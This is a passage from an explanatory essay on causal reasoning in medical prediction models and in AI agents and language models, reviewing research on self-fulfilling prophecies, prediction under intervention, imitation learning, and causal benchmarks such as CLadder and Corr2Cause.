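In the drug example, the hospital would soon notice that 25% of treated patients were surviving instead of the predicted 74%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that harm can be harder to detect. In its example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It uses a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether a patient will live another six months, and keeps treating only those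 with the best chance. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the results might be:

| | Slow-growing tumour: alive after six months | Fast-growing tumour: alive after six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
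| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises because the difference between the groups has grown. Someone who looked only at the AUC would think the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. A hospital used to treat everyone or no one, a model divides patients into two groups, and the hospital now treats only one of them. Since treatment changes for only one group, a higher AUC means the groups' outcomes have moved apart. This is bad if patients with a poor outlook have lost a useful treatment. If the hospital used to treat no one and now successfully treats patients at high risk, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A manager who saw the fall might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

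How well the model predicted outcomes in the old records doesn't affect whether using it is harmful, so a good result in a validation study doesn't rule out harm. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC. The proofs don't cover the usual situation, in which hospitals already treated some patients and not others, but they do show that a high AUC after deployment is not evidence of benefit.

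Another common check is *calibration*. In a calibrated model, about 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% survive, for example. The radiotherapy model fails this check after deployment, because only 20 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive. But a useful model can fail it too. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If doctors respond to its warnings and prevent the problem with fluids and drugs, the model will appear to overestimate the risk.

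van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, its use has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. They call such models useless for treatment decisions, though a patient might still value an accurate forecast for other reasons, such as putting her affairs in order.

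The theorem applies to models that don't use the treatment as an input. In the drug example, the predictor that uses treatment and blood pressure stays calibrated when doctors follow it, and survival still rises from 44.2% to 47.1%. The predictor stays calibrated because doctors change which patients get the drug, but not the chance of survival for a patient with a given blood pressure and treatment.

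Retraining can also reinforce a mistake. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a hospital connects patients to a machine that oxygenates their blood only if their predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. Even if the machine later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it.

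*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction that they would do poorly. This would help, but doctors may have treated those patients because they looked stronger than their records suggested, which would make the treatment seem better than it is. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that acting on a prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If a patient would have died even with treatment, withholding it does her no harm, but nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

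### Predicting the result of each option

A more direct approach is to predict what would happen under each treatment, which researchers call *prediction under intervention*. Doctors in Britain use the QRISK model to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. It helps them decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, but it isn't built to predict how taking statins would change the patient's risk.

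Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that ordinary prediction models often get the direction of a drug's effect wrong. Blood-pressure drugs can appear to raise the risk of heart disease, as we would expect if doctors prescribe them to people already at high risk. One remedy is to replace the model's estimate of the drug's effect with one from randomised trials.

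This can count a drug's benefit twice when the patient comes back. Suppose her risk is 20%, and a drug would cut it by a fifth, to 16%, entirely by lowering her blood pressure. At her next visit, the lower blood pressure alone brings the model's estimate down to 16%. The model then takes off another fifth because she is on the drug, which gives 12.8%. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to use her blood pressure from before she started treatment.

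A model can handle diet, exercise and other interventions through their effects on variables it already includes, such as blood pressure. This assumes that two interventions with the same effect on blood pressure also have the same effect on heart disease through blood pressure, much like the disputed assumption that every way of losing weight has the same effect. The causal diagram must also be right, and the separate effects must be additive on the model's scale.

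Sperrin and colleagues tried the approach on records of 4 million people in Britain. Fixing the effects at their causal values made the predictions less accurate, so they used an ordinary predictor for a patient's first visit and a causal model for any changes after it. A measure of calibration error fell from 0.005 to 0.001. So a model can include causal effects and still forecast well. But good calibration can't show that the effects are correct, because it compares predictions only with what happened under the care patients received.

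### Separating illness from care

In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) examine whether medical records can be used to separate a patient's illness from the way doctors responded to it. They imagine a computer system that flags patients at high risk of sepsis in two hospitals. Of the flagged patients, 67.6% die in one hospital, here called Northside, and 77.3% in the other, Southside.

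The hospitals may be equally good at treating sepsis. If 30% of Northside's patients and 70% of Southside's have it, and the flag is wrong 10% of the time at both, then a larger share of the flagged patients at Southside have sepsis. Alternatively, the flag may always be right and Southside may give worse care. Both explanations fit the figures exactly. Moving a patient with sepsis from Northside to Southside would raise her risk of death by 9.6 percentage points if Southside's care is worse, but would have no effect if only the mix of patients differs.

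More records of the same kind would not answer the question. Shahin and colleagues prove that it can be answered if both hospitals give every patient a test that captures everything about the illness that affects survival. Two imperfect tests can also be enough if their errors are independent, each test is equally accurate in both hospitals, and the hospitals have different proportions of ill patients. Laboratory scientists may be able to check these assumptions. Randomly varying which patients get a test would provide further evidence.

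Missing test results cause a related problem. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, a blood test that nobody had performed appeared as a zero, and the model gave patients with a zero a lower risk. Doctors had probably not ordered the test for patients who looked healthy, so the zero helped the model predict risk by reflecting the doctor's judgement instead of the patient's blood. If the hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, every patient would have a zero and would look safer to the model.

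Information about care can still help raise an alarm. Shahin and colleagues mention CONCERN, a system that uses patterns in how nurses record their observations to predict when patients are getting worse. Researchers evaluated it in a randomised trial across several sites. The trial could show whether using the system helped patients, even if nobody could separate illness from care in its predictions.

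### When a predictor supports an intervention

If an action doesn't affect the predicted outcome, a decision-maker needs only an accurate forecast and a good idea of what the action is worth under each possible outcome. The forecast has to stay accurate in the conditions where she uses it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, was inaccurate in an outside evaluation. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

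Even when an action is meant to change the outcome, a risk score can show whom to treat first if the people at highest risk also benefit most. Suppose trials show that a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter. It would prevent five heart attacks among 100 people with a 20% risk, but only one among 100 with a 4% risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues expect cholesterol drugs to follow this pattern. The radiotherapy and hypertension examples don't follow it, so doctors in those cases would need to know how the treatment's effect varies between patients.

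Without that knowledge, the predictor has to estimate the outcome under each option. The treatment must be one of its inputs, and the other inputs must remove confounding without hiding part of the effect. The records must include similar patients who received each option, and the treatment given in practice must be the same as the one recorded. The estimated effects must carry over to the people the hospital will treat. A system that can try actions and observe the results needs fewer of these assumptions.

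A correct estimate of an effect cannot improve decisions if people ignore it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended programmes for unemployed people based on the programmes' estimated effects. The caseworkers largely disregarded it. In education, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising scheme based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The scheme combined predictions with help for students, so the trial measured their combined effect. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that the system had little or no effect.

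van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend *cluster-randomised trials*, in which chance determines which doctors or hospitals get access to a predictor. Such a trial needs no causal diagram, and it includes the effects of doctors ignoring the predictions or relying on them too much. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed.

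*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) considers models that keep changing after deployment and trigger an intervention when a patient's predicted risk reaches a threshold. People just above and just below a threshold are often similar, so comparing them can reveal the intervention's effect without a trial. But the comparison applies only to people near the threshold. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% could learn whether treatment helps patients at 21%, but would need other evidence for patients at 60%.

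## What agents and language models learn about causes

A predictor trained on a hospital's records learns only from what the hospital's doctors chose to do. An *agent*, such as a robot or a game-playing program, chooses its own actions and can learn from their results. A *language model*, a program trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text, learns from what people have written, including their reports of experiments.

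### Acting as a source of data

Reinforcement learning gives an agent layer 2 data because the agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) matches Pearl's three layers to an agent's seeing, doing and imagining.

Suppose a program takes over prescribing in the invented hospital where the drug saves resistant patients and kills everyone else. At first it decides at random whether to treat each patient. About 25% of the patients it treats survive, against 40% of the others, so it soon learns that the drug lowers survival overall, which the old records of treatment and survival could not have shown. If it also records blood pressure, it can learn to give the drug only to patients with hypertension, and it doesn't need a causal diagram to learn either of these things.

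This works because the program's choices depend only on the coin and, later, on a blood pressure reading it has recorded. Researchers call learning from one's own choices *online learning*, and learning from data produced by someone else's choices *off-policy learning*. A program that studied the doctors' records would have to make the same assumption about confounding as the health official did. Many standard methods build in such an assumption by treating the recorded state as a complete summary of everything relevant.

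Experiments can harm patients. While the program chooses treatments by coin toss, only 32.5% of patients survive, compared with 44.2% under the doctors. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe ways to learn what one can from confounded records before experimenting. The program's results also apply only to the conditions in which it experimented. If those conditions change, it can experiment again, but more patients may die in the meantime.

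### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent can make good decisions immediately after any of a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

In their setting, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. The decision doesn't affect the environment, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The changes are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value according to a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or swapping yes and no. They also include mixtures, in which chance determines which intervention occurs. The agent knows which change has been made but can't practise in the new conditions. Its *regret* is the best possible average payoff minus its own.

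Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ after every such change, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Then, for almost all environments, its decisions determine an approximate causal diagram of everything that affects the payoff. They also determine an estimate P′ of how each variable v depends on its direct causes pa, with

|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ).

The error γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The diagram may leave out weak effects, but every arrow in it is correct. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes.

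The proof recovers the model by finding the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes. The barometer shows how this works. With the earlier costs of $1 for carrying an umbrella and $5 for getting soaked, the agent should carry one when the chance of a storm is above 20%. It can't see the sky or the needle. We tell it that, with probability q, something has made a storm certain, and that otherwise someone has pushed the needle down. If s is the chance of a storm after someone pushes the needle down, the overall chance is

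q + (1 − q)s.

A perfect agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches about 4.8%. Setting the overall chance to 20% at that point gives s = 16%, which is the ordinary storm rate, so pushing the needle has no effect. An agent that mistook the association for an effect would expect a storm 60% of the time and carry the umbrella even when q was zero. If the agent's regret could be as high as 10 cents, the same switching point would show only that s was between about 14% and 18%.

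Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 small simulated environments, each with two hidden variables. They let the agent's regret be as large as 30% of the difference in value between its two options. Its decisions still revealed which variable caused the other about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with every local intervention on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that agents able to handle fewer changes will have learned less of the causal model. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge those patients' risks without trial and error, she needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli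 and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products.

Each change is also surgical, leaving the other mechanisms alone. Cartwright's toaster and carburettor would seldom change this way. An agent could handle their ordinary faults well without meeting the theorem's conditions, and the theorem doesn't establish what such an agent would have to know.

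### Why this doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem

Recovering a whole causal model from a list of decisions is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, which rules out working out every effect from associations alone. The changes are themselves interventions, so a list of the best decisions after each change contains layer 2 information. It is still surprising that so little of this information is enough, since the agent makes only one kind of decision and may never observe most of the variables.

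The agent must have acquired its knowledge either by experiencing interventions or through assumptions built into its design. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data and assumptions aren't enough to determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, so no agent can be this adaptable. Suppose a predictor has learned from records how often patients with a fever have flu, and a hospital then gives every patient a drug that lowers fever. To adjust its predictions, the predictor would need the information that flu causes fever and not the reverse, but the records are consistent with either direction.

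### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that pursue many different goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A *world model* in this paper is an estimate of those probabilities. Researchers also use the term for other things, including video generators and learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

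A goal can require the agent to complete up to n steps in order, or offer it a choice between two such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of each probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if an action has a 50% chance of leading to some state, and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of that chance is within 7.5 percentage points of the true value. With goals of up to 1,001 steps, it is within 2.4 points.

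The method again relies on choices. Suppose a robot can press a switch that doesn't always work. We tell it to press the switch 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for at most 70 successes or more than 70. A competent robot will aim for the likelier result, and its first action can show which it has chosen. By varying the threshold of 70, we can find where its choice changes and so estimate roughly how often the switch works.

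The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly even though one can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. But the method still seems to work when agents violate the theorem's assumptions. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

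These probabilities are layer 2 facts, because they describe what follows an action, but they don't cover every causal relation. Suppose the state includes air pressure and the barometer needle, and the agent can't change either. To plan, it needs to know how the two change over time, but it doesn't need to know which one moves the other unless someone starts pushing the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

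In the paper's title, "contain" means only that someone could work out a world model from the agent's choices. The theorem does not show that the agent uses such a model to plan. It also covers only agents that see the whole state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part.

### Copying an expert

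An agent can avoid dangerous experiments by learning from records to imitate an expert. Imitation can fail if the expert knew something the learner doesn't.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, so every box opened in the records contains a prize. A learner that hasn't been told can only choose at random, and it will find the frog half the time. The prize's location is a confounder because it affects both the expert's choice and the result. If the learner treats its own choice like the expert's, it will be certain of a prize whichever box it picks. The paper calls this a *self-delusion*.

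The mistake can persist even when the results keep contradicting it. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a learner without this knowledge plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, so a learner that treats its own choice as an expert's will double those odds after the loss. In one simulation, such a learner played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best.

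The remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, so that it learns only from their results. Learners that did this tried several machines and moved towards the best one. Researchers can train a system to behave this way by letting it act and asking an expert at each step what she would have done. Ortega and colleagues argue that records of the expert's past behaviour, however many, are not enough in general without assumptions about what she knew. The problem is small if the learner's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives an example in which the problem cannot be solved, where a learner has to copy a driver's speed without any information about the speed limit.

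Language models can make the same mistake with their own text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that invents a menu item and then treats its own statement as evidence of what is on the menu.

Imitation can also fail because the learner sees too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts the driver's braking well, because braking usually continues for a while, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, however, the light doesn't come on until the network brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

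"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports several simulated tasks in which extra information made a network better at predicting an expert's actions but worse at the task itself. In the video game Pong, the extra information was the player's previous move, added to the screen. The paper also cites an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. Networks that could see the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving more accurately than networks that couldn't, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing these networks on more of the expert's records would have favoured the worse drivers.

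To correct the error, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could base its actions on any subset of the variables. They then found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert about selected situations, both of which add layer 2 information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also treats the braking example as a case of hidden confounding, because a hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light.

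### Learning how to experiment from records

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that, despite the failures of imitation, a system can at least learn how to run experiments without intervening during training.

Researchers created systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal diagram each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn, then used the results to make a particular variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a neural network to copy the expert's actions from records. In all the training examples, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. They then gave the network new systems in which D was the main influence on E, and let it experiment. It found the effect and used it to achieve nearly the best possible results. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched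 simple rules based on correlations.

The network succeeded where the learner with the two boxes failed because the expert based its final choice only on the results of its experiments, which were in the records. The network still had to intervene on each new system, and follow-up tests confirmed that observation alone was not enough. It had learned a method that works for many systems, and it used its own experiments to find the facts about each one.

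Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In the task, objects varied in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. The model could find out which property it was by changing objects and choosing one. The researchers first gave it four worked examples in which the property was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. When the third property determined the reward instead, the model could discover this, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

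These systems were small and had no loops, and the network already had a list of the variables. A scientist often has to work out what to measure before she can vary it. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that learning from records is as good as learning by acting.

### Are language models causal parrots?

Pearl argued that a system trained only on observed data can't answer questions about interventions. Language models seem to be such systems, at least during their initial training on text, before any training by trial and error. Yet they answer many causal questions correctly.

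In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) use the example of altitude and temperature to explain how a language model can learn causal facts from text. A researcher could measure both in many places and try to infer that altitude affects temperature. A language model can instead learn this from an encyclopedia article that states it. They call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, because the causal assumptions the theorem demands are present in the data.

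"Causal Parrots" defines a *meta* structural causal model as one whose layer 1 facts answer layer 2 questions about another model. For instance, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because they are richer. The figures for chocolate and prizes don't reveal this, but articles that explain the connection do, and a program can observe their wording.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. They call such a model a "causal parrot", one that recites causal knowledge without understanding it. They concede that the conjecture would be extremely difficult to prove, because someone would have to identify the source of the causal facts in the training text.

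Lampinen and colleagues object that learning from text differs from learning from observations, because text can report the results of experiments, and these are still experimental results for someone who only reads about them. Text also describes how people chose their experiments and what they concluded, so a model might learn a method as well as facts. Their test with Chinchilla supports this, since the model found an answer that its examples didn't contain.

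Some of Zečević and colleagues' own results also count against the strongest version of their conjecture. They told models, for example, that one made-up thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then asked whether the first causes the third. GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered all six of these questions correctly without worked examples. Its training data can't have included what a made-up thing such as a "Quab" causes. The data may have included many arguments of the same form, but applying a familiar form of argument to new premises is different from reciting a fact. Zečević and colleagues were more cautious about GPT-4's good answers to other questions, because an earlier version of their paper might have been in its training data.

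Pearl once dismissed large models as "castles in the air", according to Zečević and colleagues, but he has since changed his position. In a 2023 interview with Dana Mackenzie for Amstat News, he said that his hierarchy's restrictions no longer held because "text may contain information on levels two and three". The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes him as saying that he has had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for causal information in the training text. He made a similar point to Aleksander Molak, according to the summary *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*.

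The theorem still holds. If the invented hospital wrote out its records of treatment and survival as sentences, a language model trained on those sentences alone could learn no more about the drug's effect than the original predictor could. If it also read the report of a randomised trial, it could learn that the drug lowers survival. The trial report contains layer 2 information about patients, even though the model only observes the words. Wu and Yu argue in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that language models refute Pearl's criticism of AI, but that it still makes sense to equip machines with structural causal models for causal inference.

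Reading also has a disadvantage that experimenting doesn't, because text contains false causal claims alongside true ones and a model trained to predict text learns to reproduce both. If newspapers kept reporting that owning bookshelves protects people's gums, a model would have to reproduce that claim to predict their text accurately.

### Recalling, calculating and discovering

An agent or language model can answer a causal question correctly by recalling a known effect, calculating an effect with a causal model it was given, or discovering an effect that nobody has described. A test of one of these abilities may provide little evidence about the others.

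Questions about familiar causes mostly test recall. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that methods based on these models outperformed existing algorithms on several causal tasks, including deciding which of two named variables causes the other. Traditional algorithms try to infer this from measurements, but a language model can use the names. Someone who reads the words "altitude" and "temperature" can tell which affects the other without any measurements. This makes language models useful for drafting a causal diagram, but their success with familiar variables doesn't show that they could find the direction of an unfamiliar effect.

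Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two tests in 2023 that make recall less useful. Each problem in CLadder contains a description of a causal diagram, some probabilities, and a yes-or-no question from one of Pearl's three layers. For example, a problem might give survival rates with and without a drug for patients with high and normal blood pressure, say how common each group is, and ask whether the drug would raise survival overall. Some problems use invented words or contradict common sense, so that a model can't rely on what it has read. GPT-4 answered about 62% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, and about 70% when prompted to work through the steps of a causal calculation.

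The Corr2Cause benchmark tests whether language models can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of which variables are correlated and which are independent. For example, a model might be told that A and B are independent but become associated when C is held fixed, and have to decide whether C could be their common cause. The 17 models in the first study did little better than guessing. Further training on similar questions raised their scores greatly, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. The trained models had apparently learned features of the wording instead of a general method.

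In 2025, Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar found that OpenAI and DeepSeek models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on Corr2Cause than earlier models had.

Emadi describes language models' results on causal benchmarks as uneven, and suggests that one reason is how much observations can leave out about interventions. Each question in CLadder and Corr2Cause contains everything needed to answer it, so mistakes on them come from errors in reasoning rather than missing information. A perfect score would show that a model can calculate effects from correct assumptions, but not that it can tell which assumptions are correct for a real hospital.

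Discovery is harder to test because the answer must not be in the training text. Chinchilla's task with the coloured objects was a simple example. The model had to choose experiments and interpret their results. For a new drug, a language model might combine what it has read about similar drugs with a hospital's records. Causal knowledge from the text would supply the assumptions that the records lack, which is consistent with Cartwright's "no causes in, no causes out". Researchers could measure how well this works by asking a model to predict the results of randomised trials that are still running. The RCT-DUPLICATE team made such predictions from insurance records.
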